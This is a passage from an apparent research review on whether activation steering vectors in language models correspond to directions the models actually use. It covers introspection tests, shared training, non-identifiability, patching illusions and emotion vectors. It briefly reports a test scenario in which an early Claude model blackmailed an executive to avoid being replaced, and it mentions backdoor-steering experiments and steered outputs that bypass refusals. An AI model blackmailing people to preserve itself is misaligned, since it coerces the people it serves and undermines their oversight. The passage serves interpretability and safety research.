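In the main reply, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B with several versions of the question. With three versions, both models reported a fair number of the injections and never reported one when there was none. The models therefore weren't just saying "yes" to everything, but a general disturbance could still explain their reports, because the trials without an injection contained no disturbance.

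Their other experiments address that problem more directly. If some vectors just happened to point toward "yes", one direction should explain which concepts Gemma detects. The team split each concept vector into its component along the direction that separates detected from undetected concepts, and the remainder. Replacing the first part of a detected concept's vector with that of an undetected concept lowered detection from 66% to 39%, but replacing the remainder instead lowered it almost as much, to 44%. They also took pairs of detectable concepts and subtracted one vector from the other. In 23% of pairs, Gemma reported an injection for both A − B and B − A, which a push toward "yes" couldn't produce, since reversing the vector would reverse the push.

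The team then traced part of the mechanism. Some features in the layers after the injection respond to disturbances in many different directions, and they switch off later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". This suggests that the model detects something rather than just becoming uncertain. But it seems to detect that its activations are unusual. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, and Macar and colleagues point out that it is no surprise if a model says "bread" after someone adds a bread direction. Even if they are right about detection, their finding provides little evidence that the bread vector matches the model's own representation of bread.

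*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested several explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors generally undermine the case for introspection, at least in open models. He also says we can't yet draw definitive conclusions, partly because outsiders can't run these experiments on the most capable models.

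Joy steering may have a milder version of the same problem. If neutral prompts give a joy score close to the bottom of the scale, any disturbance that makes the text more erratic can only raise the score. This would happen in every model and look like a replication. Using prompts that score near the middle of the scale would help, because there would then be no reason to expect a general disturbance to raise the score rather than lower it. The earlier cross-concept control, the equivalent of asking about oceans after injecting masquerades, would also help.

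### Models with the same ancestors

Models from different developers learn from overlapping web text, and more and more of that text was written by other models. Some developers also train one model to imitate the output of another, which is called distillation. In 2025, DeepSeek released Qwen and Llama models that it had trained on the output of its own R1 model. A researcher who steered one of each would seem to have tested two separate families, but both models had learned from R1. Similarly, MiniCPM-o's developers built it partly from Qwen3-8B, which isn't apparent from its name.

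*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models to measure how similar the models are. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models guessed at random among the wrong ones, they would agree only a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture agreed more often, but larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they shared neither.

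This makes the answer-following problem worse. If good models prefer the same wrong answers, a vector that strengthens existing preferences will succeed and fail on roughly the same questions in all of them. Researchers could easily mistake that agreement for a shared truthfulness direction. Shared errors also make a second judge from another developer less independent than it seems.

However, shared mistakes on exam questions don't measure how strongly steering errors are correlated. Two models could give the same wrong answers and still respond differently to a vector. In the concept injection experiments, even two models from the same family, Qwen-1.7B and Qwen-32B, moved in opposite directions.

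Similar training methods can also produce similar behaviour without shared data. Macar and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from successive stages of training. The base version and the version trained to imitate good responses couldn't distinguish trials with an injected steering vector from trials without one. The ability appeared only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The team got the same result when they applied preference training themselves to OLMo and to the base version of Gemma 3 27B.

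The ability depended on the contrast between better and worse responses in the training pairs, and their subject matter made little difference. Removing any one subject left the ability intact, and training on any one subject produced it to some extent. Since many developers use some form of preference training, the same behaviour could appear in all their models even if their preference data had nothing in common. A replication limited to chat models can't distinguish an effect of this training from something the models learned about the world.

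When developers publish a model's training stages, researchers can test a joy vector in the base version. If it already works there, later training can't be the original cause. Panickssery and colleagues' results are some reassurance, because vectors from the base version of Llama 2 worked in the chat version. Shared web text is harder to rule out, since nearly all large language models learn from it. Researchers could train small models on separate collections of text, with no synthetic data, but such models may write too poorly to test something like joy. Murphy and Brostow's transfer into image classifiers trained without text avoids this problem, but only for visible objects.

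### Failures that nobody reports

A false result can also appear to replicate because researchers leave out the failures. With the pass rates from the earlier worked example, five successes in five models favour a real direction over noise by 1.9 million to 1. If the researchers had left out seven other models where the vector failed, the full record would favour noise by almost 4 to 1, but readers couldn't tell this from the five published results.

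The concept injection results show how much the choice of models can matter. Without falsifying anything or searching for a good layer, researchers could have reported opposite results, each replicated in two model families. They could have reported strong detection if they had tested only Qwen-1.7B and Llama-3B, which scored +4.14 and +3.27, and the opposite if they had tested only Qwen-32B and OLMo-7B, which scored −2.83 and −2.79.

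Selecting concepts by how well they steer can also make a false result replicate. Suppose a researcher tries 40 concepts in one model, keeps the five that steer best, and then tests those five in other models. If the original successes were noise, most of them would fail in the second model, so this is a good check against chance. But if they came from easy questions or a helpful answer format, the researcher would have picked the concepts with the strongest artefacts, and their repeated success in other models would look like confirmation.

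Some failures do get published. The blog post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports that a fine-grained search over steering strengths and a further search over layers produced no response that met Lindsey's strict criteria. At high strengths the model reliably named the concept, but the text was nonsense. Harabor and colleagues report that a direction built from six questions, taken from an earlier Anthropic post on detecting backdoors, worked no better than random directions. They also found no single steering intervention that switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. Both accounts are online posts, so a reviewer who searches only journals and conference papers could easily miss them.

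These posts show that steering fails in some models, but not how many other failures remain unpublished. The best protection is to fix the list of models and concepts before the first test and report every result. Tan and colleagues partly did this by drawing three sets at random from each category of persona questions, so they could not pick the ones that worked. Many of the behaviours they drew were hard or impossible to steer. A study of a few hand-picked concepts would probably get much more favourable results, and would likely get them again in the next model.

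## Can many different directions produce the same effect?

A joy vector could pass every check so far and still be only one of many vectors that would pass. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the observations fit only one answer or fit many equally well. If hundreds of directions can make a model write joyfully, finding one of them is weak evidence that the model represents joy along that direction.

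### Directions the output ignores

For a small push, the change in the output is roughly proportional to the push. If a researcher adds a·v to an activation, the model's logits change by about

a·J·v

where J, the Jacobian, is a grid of numbers with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each entry of the activation. Each number is the rate at which one logit changes as one entry changes. Now suppose that J·v0 = 0 for some other vector v0. Then

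J·(v + v0) = J·v + J·v0 = J·v

so steering with v + v0 has the same effect as steering with v. The vectors that J turns into zero make up its null space, and the researcher can add any of them to v without changing the output.

In a toy model with three-dimensional activations, a single logit has J = (1, 0, 0) on one prompt. The vectors v = (2, 0, 0) and v' = (2, 5, 0) both raise the logit by 2, although their cosine similarity is only 0.37, so their effects on this prompt can't distinguish them. But J depends on the prompt, because the later layers respond differently to different activations. If J = (1, 0.5, 0) on a second prompt, v still raises the logit by 2, but v' raises it by 4.5.

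| Vector | Effect on the first prompt | Effect on the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 5, 0) | 2 | 4.5 |
| (2, 0, 5) | 2 | 2 |

The second prompt shows that v' is not equivalent to the original vector, but it doesn't show this for the vector in the last row. Testing varied prompts therefore shrinks the set of equivalent vectors, but it can't rule out a component that has no effect on the model on any prompt.

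The toy J must have a null space because it has one row and three columns, but a real J has perhaps 50,000 rows and 4,000 columns, so it need not have one. A real model probably has many directions with weak effects and few or none with exactly zero effect. Many vectors would then have nearly the same effect, and how many count as equivalent would depend on how small a difference the test can detect.

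Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) show in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that whether two steering vectors appear equivalent can depend on the test. They looked for the directions along which small changes to a steering vector cause the largest swings in behaviour. They argue that these directions depend mostly on J, a quantity that varies erratically from one input to the next. They then removed the 15 most sensitive directions from mean-difference vectors in three models, which took away 1% to 5% of each vector's squared length and left its cosine similarity with the original above 0.97. The trimmed and original vectors had almost the same effect on next-token probabilities, but when the models wrote 80 to 150 tokens, the trimmed vector did better in all 25 conditions. Neither a high nor a low cosine similarity is enough to establish whether two vectors have the same effect.

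### Random additions that seem to change nothing

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes the best-known case for non-uniqueness. Its proof extends the null-space argument above to many prompts by stacking their Jacobians. Adding a vector leaves the outputs unchanged on every prompt only if the vector lies in the null space of every Jacobian. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that more prompts won't resolve the non-uniqueness, because different prompts test the same small set of directions. If J varies across prompts as much as Azizi and colleagues suggest, this conclusion is too pessimistic.

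The proof also requires J to have a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that J could in principle respond to every direction, but they cite evidence that networks use far fewer dimensions than they have. They estimate 57 of 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B and 139 of 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B, based on activations from 200 prompts rather than on J. Once their average is subtracted, 200 activations can't span more than 199 dimensions, so at least 90% of Qwen's dimensions would have counted as unused no matter what the model did with them. The later layers could also respond to pushes in directions that the activations from those prompts don't span.

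In their main experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath built mean-difference vectors for five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They added a random vector at right angles to each one and compared the text generated with the original and altered vectors. Trait scores differed by an average of about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, well below 0.2, which researchers usually call a small effect.

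The added vector had length 1, but they don't give the lengths of the steering vectors. If v also has length 1, the addition lowers the cosine similarity to 0.71, which is a fair test. If v has length 10, the similarity is 0.995, and the experiment compares a vector with a near copy of itself. Mean-difference vectors can be much longer than 10, as the fear vectors mentioned earlier were.

Additions of the same length as v moved the logits 54% to 105% as much as v did, whereas vectors in the null space would not have moved them at all. So if the trait scores stayed the same, it was because the scores didn't measure what had changed.

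It is also doubtful that the vectors steered much. Another version of the paper, with three traits, includes a condition that adds the random vector without v. According to the null-space argument, this should have had no effect, yet it achieved 96% to 102% of v's score. The simplest explanation is that v also had very little effect. The scores came from word lists and stylistic features, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reported percentages imply that formality was already around 0.9. If the comparison used raw scores, two vectors with no effect would also have matched almost perfectly.

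That version also required the two vectors' scores to correlate strongly for the vectors to count as equivalent. The correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.41. Random variation between outputs might explain such low values, but that much noise would also make the test miss many real differences.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's other evidence is that two methods of building a vector for the same trait gave cosine similarities between −0.54 and +0.32. At −0.54, it seems more likely that one of the vectors worked badly or had the wrong sign than that both worked equally well. If two vectors of equal length had the same effect because they shared one working component, a similarity of −0.54 would mean that this component made up at most 23% of each vector's squared length and that the remaining parts pointed in clearly opposed directions. Unrelated parts would be nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands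 of dimensions.

Their conclusion may still be right, because there is better evidence for it. Two of the sentiment vectors that Sadeghi and Becker transferred to Gemma were nearly at right angles to Gemma's own vector, yet had most of that vector's effect.

### Is the working part unique?

Any vector splits into a part in the null space, which has no effect, and a part at right angles to it, the effective part. On the toy model's first prompt, (2, 5, 0) splits into a null-space part, (0, 5, 0), and an effective part, (2, 0, 0). Every vector with the same effect has the same effective part. The null-space argument therefore shows that a researcher can add a component with no effect to a steering vector, but it doesn't show that two different effective parts can produce the same effect. A model could represent joy along exactly one direction and still respond identically to thousands of vectors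 that combine that direction with different null-space parts.

This holds when the vectors have the same effect on the whole output. Steering studies usually measure much less, often a single joy score. The Jacobian of one score has one row and thousands of columns, so many vectors raise the score by the same amount while having different effects on the rest of the text. For example, one might also make the model polite, and another might add exclamation marks.

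Additional measurements can distinguish vectors that seem to have the same effect. Kocielnik and colleagues found that some risk vectors changed questionnaire answers but not behaviour, while others changed both. They would have missed this difference if they had used only questionnaires.

### Eight hundred ways to write code

People noticed the problem in practice before anyone proved it. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (July 2024), Jacob G-W started with a vector that made a small Qwen model answer questions in Python. When asked how to build a bomb, for instance, the steered model defined a class called Bomb. He then used gradient descent to search for a new vector at layer 8 that was at right angles to the original but would lead to the same activations at layer 16. He repeated the search, each time requiring the new vector to be at right angles to every vector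 found so far.

Roughly the first 800 vectors made the model write code, mostly in Python but sometimes in other languages. Later ones mostly led to refusals or to answers the model would normally refuse to give. The search matched activations on a single prompt, but the vectors also worked on other prompts.

The new vectors were longer than the original, with lengths of around 20 compared with 7. When he shortened some of them to 7, the model went back to refusing.

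One explanation is that the 800 vectors all contain a little of the same coding direction. If vectors are at right angles to one another, the squares of their cosine similarities with any one direction add up to at most 1. If 800 such vectors are equally similar to the coding direction, each has a cosine similarity of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035, with it. A vector of length 20 would then have a component of at most about 0.7 along that direction. The original vector had length 7, but its component may have been just as small. It came from a search for any vector with a large effect on later layers, so it may have been a poor estimate of the coding direction. If its cosine similarity with that direction was 0.1, its component was also 0.7.

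Averaging the vectors partly tests whether they share a direction, because it keeps any shared component and mostly cancels the rest. The average of the first 20 vectors produced no code, but a reader of the post pointed out that it was too short to work, since averaging 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 gives a vector of length about 4.5. When Jacob G-W scaled the averages back up, they did produce code, as expected if the vectors share a component. The results for his other starting vectors, such as one that made the model produce science problems, were less consistent.

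The later layers might also turn quite different steering vectors into the same internal state. Another reader found that activations at layer 16 were very similar whichever coding vector was added, and much less similar with random vectors. The search was designed to produce this similarity, so the finding shows that it succeeded but doesn't explain how.

Comparing the 800 vectors with a mean-difference vector built from code and ordinary prose would help decide between the two explanations. If the 800 vectors share a direction, most should have a small positive similarity with the mean difference. If the similarities scatter around zero, the claim that a single linear direction explains the effect becomes hard to defend.

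### Vectors that depend on the random seed

Ordinary training can produce different vectors even when nothing requires them to differ. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) gave a Python function a meaningless name and showed Gemma 3 12B examples of its inputs and outputs. They trained a vector, which they added only where the name appeared, until the model could predict the outputs. The model could then often describe the function in words or code without having been told what it was.

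Five training runs for the same function, each with a different random seed, produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. The trained vectors also differed from a simpler vector, the average activation on the function's real name minus the activation on the meaningless name. They were no closer to the simpler vector for their own function than to those for other functions. In early layers, the simpler vector also worked well.

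The null-space argument may explain part of this disagreement. Training adjusts a vector only in directions that affect the output, so the vector's starting component in the null space doesn't change. In the toy model with J = (1, 0, 0), training toward an effect of 2 would end at (2, 5, 0) from a starting point of (0, 5, 0), but at (2, 0, 0) from (0, 0, 0). If the five runs started from different random vectors, some of their disagreement could be leftover noise that had no effect on the output. Averaging many runs would cancel most of this noise, and starting each run from zero would avoid it.

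Computing a mean-difference vector involves no random seed, so the same texts always give the same vector. But the vector is unique only for that formula. A different formula could give a different vector that steers the model equally well, and the steering effect wouldn't show which of the two the model uses.

### One direction, four tasks

A single direction can also produce several different effects. In November 2026, Hewitt published a vector, trained by gradient descent, that had four strengths. At each strength it steered toward a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and not toward the other three. Increasing the strength therefore changes the behaviour, whereas the linear representation hypothesis predicts more of the same behaviour.

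Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered toward a different task, while their sum steered toward a third, unrelated task. Adding steering vectors was already known to be unreliable. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) found that merging vectors for several behaviours into one was largely unsuccessful, although adding them separately at different places in the model looked promising. His result is more surprising because the sum had a specific effect that neither vector had alone, rather than just working badly.

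Neither result would be possible if the effect were exactly a·J·v, since doubling the strength would only double the effect, and the effect of a sum of vectors would be the sum of their effects. The null-space argument relies on the same approximation, so it weakens as steering gets stronger. Suppose a logit changes by x + 0.04y² when the push is (x, y, 0). At a tenth of full strength, (2, 0, 0) and (2, 5, 0) raise the logit by 0.20 and 0.21, which would be hard to tell apart. At full strength, they raise it by 2 and 3. Comparing vectors at several strengths can therefore distinguish some that look alike under a single weak push.

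An obvious objection is that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural, because each has thousands of adjustable numbers and he optimised it to produce only a handful of behaviours. Gradient descent can find such a vector, but that doesn't mean doubling the strength of a mean-difference vector for joy would turn it into a vector for something else.

Hewitt anticipated this argument and disagrees. He sees no reason to call mean differences more natural, since averages of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions are also odd objects. He adds that trained vectors steer better and damage the text less. He thinks anyone who believes the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples. He grants that such a definition may exist, and that his results don't rule out that some directions are truly linear.

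The blog post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that vectors trained on one example can control behaviours such as refusal across many inputs, so their effect can't depend only on the wording of the training prompt. This gives some reason to take trained vectors seriously, but it doesn't answer the objection, because it doesn't show that the model's activations ever move along them without steering.

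Hewitt is right that steering performance doesn't make the mean difference special. But the mean difference does connect the averages of two sets of activations that the model really produced, while a trained vector isn't tied to real activations in this way. This suggests that we could call a direction natural for a concept if unsteered activations move along it as the text contains more of the concept. Jacob G-W proposed a similar test for his 800 vectors. He suggested letting the model write code many times and checking whether any of the vectors were strongly present in its activations. Hewitt's vectors could be tested the same way. Until they are, his experiments are a strong reason not to assume that a vector keeps its meaning at every strength, and a weaker reason to doubt any particular joy vector.

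### What a replication can single out

Even if each of five models has many vectors that make it write joyfully, those vectors can be a tiny fraction of all possible vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, fewer than one random vector in ten billion has a cosine similarity above 0.1 with a given direction. If the mean-difference recipe finds a working vector in all five models, that is still excellent evidence that it is using real information rather than noise.

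Successes across models confirm that people can control joy by adding a vector. They are not evidence that the recipe found the direction each model uses, because any vector that works should pass the test, whether or not it matches the model's own joy direction. Further successes therefore leave the odds between these two possibilities unchanged, as with the shared artefact in the earlier worked example.

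Transferring a vector from one model to another narrows the possibilities somewhat more. If the two models are unaffected by different directions, a component that does nothing in the first may have an effect in the second, which would expose it just as the second prompt exposed (2, 5, 0). If the models were rotated copies of each other, they would be unaffected by corresponding directions and the transfer would add nothing, so transfers are most informative between models that process text differently.

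### Rules that would leave only one direction

Researchers can get a unique answer by adding a rule for choosing among the vectors that work. The simplest rule is to take the shortest one. Among the toy vectors with an effect of 2 on the first prompt, the shortest is (2, 0, 0), whose useless components are all zero. Gradient descent can approximate this rule with a penalty on length.

But "shortest" depends on how one measures length. On the second prompt, where J = (1, 0.5, 0), the shortest vector with an effect of 2 is (1.6, 0.8, 0). If changes along the second axis counted double, it would be about (1.88, 0.24, 0). The model's behaviour doesn't determine which measure is correct. Park and colleagues propose a measure under which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, are at right angles. They define a concept by pairs that differ only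 in that concept. This gives the geometry a meaning, but which vector is shortest then depends on the researcher's judgement about which concepts are independent.

Another option is to assume that most pairs of texts differ in only a few concepts. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) explains why such an assumption is needed. Suppose the true directions are j for joy and e for exclamation marks. A method that only has to describe the differences between texts could just as well return j + e and j − e, because any mixture of j and e is also a mixture of these two. Steering with either would change both concepts. Undoing the mixing afterwards requires, for each concept, pairs of texts that differ only in that concept.

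Preferring sparse descriptions, which use few directions, can avoid that requirement. Describing a pair of texts that differ only in joy takes one direction if the method has found j and e, but two if it has found j + e and j − e. Over many pairs, this preference favours the true directions, and under the paper's assumptions it recovers them except for their order and scale. But the texts have to satisfy those assumptions. If joy and exclamation marks always appear together, j + e gives the sparsest description, and the method will return it with no sign of a problem.

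Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, applied the idea to mean-difference vectors. They matched activations from two sets of texts, subtracted one activation from the other in each pair, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network rebuilds each difference from a few learned directions. A vector meant to make responses unsafe contained components related to refusing, and removing these changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. This is good evidence that a vector with one label can mix several behaviours.

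It is weaker evidence that the components are the only correct ones. Hiramatsu and colleagues report that the components have distinguishable effects, but their method has language models vote to keep directions that represent distinct concepts and discard the rest. They also say they don't claim to have separated the concepts in the strict mathematical sense.

A rule for choosing a single direction may choose the wrong one, so it helps to apply several rules. A researcher could compute the shortest joy vector that works on varied prompts, a sparse component for joy, and a plain mean difference, all in the same model. If the three nearly coincided in that model, and also within models from other families, it would be much harder to argue that joy has no preferred direction. If they differed but steered equally well, it would be premature to call any one of them "the joy direction."

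## Does the model itself use the direction?

Adding a joy vector can make a model write joyfully even if the model doesn't use that direction when it normally writes joyful text. To show that a model uses a direction, researchers need evidence from its unsteered behaviour.

An effect on the output isn't enough to show that a model uses a direction to represent a concept, but it is easy to skip the further check. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) present steering as the way to establish that a model uses individual directions to represent concepts. They steered LLaVA-Next, a model that answers questions about images. When they pushed a photo of hay bales on a farm toward "pizza", the model described a picnic.

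### A pathway that normally does nothing

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an intervention can succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. They studied activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on two inputs and copies part of one activation into the other. To patch along a single direction u of length 1, the researcher computes

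h' = h + (p' − p)·u

where h is the activation to change, p is its component along u, and p' is the other activation's component along u. This is steering with a strength that depends on a second input.

One example is a tiny network that takes a number x, turns it into the activation (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second entry plus the third. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third entry. The first entry also carries x but has no effect on the output. Changing the second entry would change the output, but the network always sets it to zero.

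Suppose x is 1, with activation (1, 0, 1), and the other input is 5, with activation (5, 0, 5). Copying the third entry gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Copying only the first or only the second entry leaves the output at 1. But patching along (0.71, 0.71, 0), the direction halfway between the first and second entries, gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5. This patch uses the difference in the first entry to change the second, which then changes the output, although the second entry never does so in normal operation.

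Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Their task used sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, so the model should answer "Mary". They trained a direction to make the model prefer the wrong name when patched from a sentence listing the names in the opposite order. In the hidden layer of one MLP block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, patching this direction closed 46.7% of the gap between the two names' logits. After they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the block's output, it closed only 13.5%. Copying the block's whole hidden activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so such directions can exist without trained weights in the block.

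A direction in the residual stream did much better, closing 140.7% of the gap, so the model now favored the wrong name on average. It still closed 127.5% without the part that has no effect on the relevant later attention heads. Earlier heads also wrote to this direction. An MLP block in GPT-2 Small compresses 3,072 hidden entries into 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its hidden space have no effect on its output. In the residual stream, every direction affected at least one later component. Researchers usually add steering vectors there, so this illusion is less of a threat to them.

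### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and say these effects reflect how networks spread information across many entries. They apply the test to the third entry of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues had used as an obviously genuine direction. Removing the part that does not affect the output shortens (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the genuine direction seems to fail as well.

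This counterexample depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length, but Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1. Wu, Geiger and colleagues say that rescaling would make the genuine direction look even worse. In this network, however, rescaling brings the output to 5, so the direction passes. The illusory direction then passes too, because the network has only one output, and every direction that affects it reduces to the same one once the part the network ignores is removed. Without rescaling, the illusory direction raises the output to 2.6, more than the genuine one does. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network with or without rescaling, which supports the reply's broader point. Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating its axes can give the illusory direction the genuine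 one's role.

The reply's objections to the experiments are stronger. Closing 46.7% of the logit gap changed GPT-2's answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues count as a failure to find anything. The gap can halve while the probability of the right name drops only from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the effect still matters, because three components of that strength together would change the answer. In another experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so each direction probably wouldn't work on other facts.

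The two teams largely agree about the data. In the reply's own tests on GPT-2, patching changed the answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time in the MLP block, close to the original results. The teams disagree about what to call a direction that affects the output partly through components with no effect of their own. The exchange didn't settle that question, but it established that a successful intervention doesn't show which pathway produced the effect.

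Mean-difference vectors are less exposed to this problem than trained ones. In the toy network, the mean difference between the inputs 5 and 1 is (4, 0, 4), which is zero in the dormant second entry. But in a real model, an entry that barely varies can still get a small value in the mean difference, and a high steering strength then multiplies that value. Strong steering can also switch on later parts of the model that joyful text normally leaves inactive.

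### Tests of natural use

Two tests look more directly at whether a model uses a direction. A prediction test measures the component along the direction while the model runs unsteered, and checks whether it predicts what the model does. A removal test deletes that component,

h' = h − (h·u)·u

and checks whether the behaviour suffers. The toy network shows what they add to steering.

| Direction | Predicts the unsteered output | Adding it changes the output | Removing it changes the output |
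|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | Yes | No | No |
| Second entry | No | Yes | No |
| Third entry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First and second together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The dormant second entry passes the steering test but fails the prediction and removal tests. The illusory direction in the last row, however, passes every test. Removing it from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which gives an output of 0, because removal, like steering, changes the dormant entry. To detect the illusion, a researcher has to test the direction's two parts separately, or trace which parts of the model write to the direction and which read from it, as Makelov and colleagues did in the residual stream.

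A direction can predict the model's output without the model using it, because the prompt may affect both. For example, a prompt about a wedding may raise the joy component and also lead to joyful text. Comparing prompts with nearly identical wording helps rule this out, as does comparing several responses to the same prompt.

Removing the joy direction can damage the model generally, which can be mistaken for evidence that the model uses that direction. The control should remove a direction along which activations normally vary about as much as they do along the joy direction, because a random direction accounts for so little of an activation that removing it will rarely matter. Removal can also have little effect even when the model does use the direction, if other components compensate. The result can also depend on how researchers choose what to remove. In their audit of 17 models, Wu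 and colleagues disabled neurons that responded selectively to one language and measured how much worse the model predicted text in each language. The damage was uneven between languages, but the asymmetry reversed when they used a different method to choose the neurons.

A relational test checks whether the relations among vectors for many concepts match the known relations among those concepts. Like the earlier comparison of emotion vectors across models, it is better evidence of what the vectors mean than of whether the model uses them.

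### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues provided some of the best evidence from prediction in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They studied the traits evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each trait, they collected answers under instructions that encouraged it and instructions that discouraged it. They then computed a vector by subtracting the average activations on the second set of answers from the average on the first. Adding this vector increased the trait in both models.

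They then measured the component along each vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. This component predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.83. However, most of the correlation came from the difference between instructions that encouraged the trait and instructions that discouraged it. Correlations were weaker among prompts of the same kind, as we would expect if the instructions were partly a common cause of both the component and the trait in the answer.

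In a second experiment, the team used further training instead of instructions. They trained the models on various datasets, some containing flawed answers, and measured how far this moved the average activation along each vector. The shift correlated with the trait's strength after training at 0.76 to 0.97, which is impressive because nobody added a vector. But when they compared a trait with the shift along another trait's vector, the correlations were still 0.34 to 0.86, so part of the result reflects a change that affects several traits together. The two models come from different families, but the same team tested both with the same recipe and automated judge.

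### Emotion concepts in Claude

The most extensive study of how a model naturally uses such directions covers a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main directions along which activations vary on neutral text.

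To test whether the emotion vectors predict the model's preferences, they asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and ranked the activities with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. They also measured the component of the model's activations along each emotion vector while the model read about each activity. The "blissful" component had a correlation of 0.71 with the activity's score, and "hostile" had −0.74. These are striking examples from 171 vectors, but with 64 activities, noise alone would rarely give even the best of 171 vectors a correlation above 0.5.

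A common cause could still explain these correlations, since an activity such as defrauding elderly people is both unpleasant to read about and something the model is trained to avoid. The team therefore steered with 35 of the vectors while the model read half of the activities. The blissful vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points, and the hostile vector lowered them by 303. A vector's correlation with the model's unsteered preferences predicted its steering effect (r = 0.85). This is much better evidence that the model uses the directions than steering or prediction alone, because if steering only activated a dormant pathway, there would be no reason for its effects to match the correlations.

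The 35 vectors are far from independent, though. Their main axis of variation runs from unpleasant to pleasant, which psychologists call valence. The whole correlation could arise because each vector contains a different amount of one valence direction. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a valence direction than for 35 separate emotion directions.

The blackmail experiment is harder to explain with valence. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns that a new system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of unsteered runs.

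| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 72% | 0% |
| Calm | 0% | 66% |

Each push was only 5% of the activation's length. The happy and sad vectors both reduced blackmail. In unsteered runs, the desperate component was higher on prompts that led to more blackmail, but there were only six prompts. Subtracting the vector also differs from removing it, because subtraction can push the component below any level it would naturally reach.

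In another experiment, the researchers changed only the dose in a message from someone who had taken Tylenol for pain. In later layers, the "terrified" component was higher when the dose was dangerous. A count of emotional words couldn't explain this, because both messages had the same ones.

### Which emotion results others have repeated

Other teams have repeated the relational part of this study. In Claude, the main axis of the emotion vectors correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, and the next axis correlated with ratings of arousal, or emotional intensity, at 0.66. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude and a layer chosen in advance. He found correlations of 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. He reasonably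 doesn't count the arousal result as replicated, because it appeared only in late layers and with the full set of emotions.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found valence correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. These are the best values over all layers and two sets of stories, so they aren't directly comparable with a result from one chosen layer. They are too high to be chance, but the pattern across layers differed greatly. In Apertus, valence was nearly absent from the first half of the layers. In Gemma, it peaked at layer 16 or earlier and then collapsed, at least on the stories that Apertus had written. Arousal depended on the stories even more. Both models reached correlations above 0.4 on Gemma's stories but stayed at or below 0.21 on Apertus's, which is a clear case of the example texts producing agreement between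 models.

Matching human ratings is also weak evidence that the model uses the direction. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 with human valence ratings in Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that the model looks up before its first layer. Sofroniew and colleagues expected such a match and describe the geometry as a sanity check.

Neither replication steered its models or tested preferences. Hollowell considered eight recent papers that build on the Claude study and found that none had reproduced its full method. Joy steering has worked in some other model families, such as Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4, but those results don't replicate the link between steering and unsteered preferences.

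### What mathematical vectors leave out

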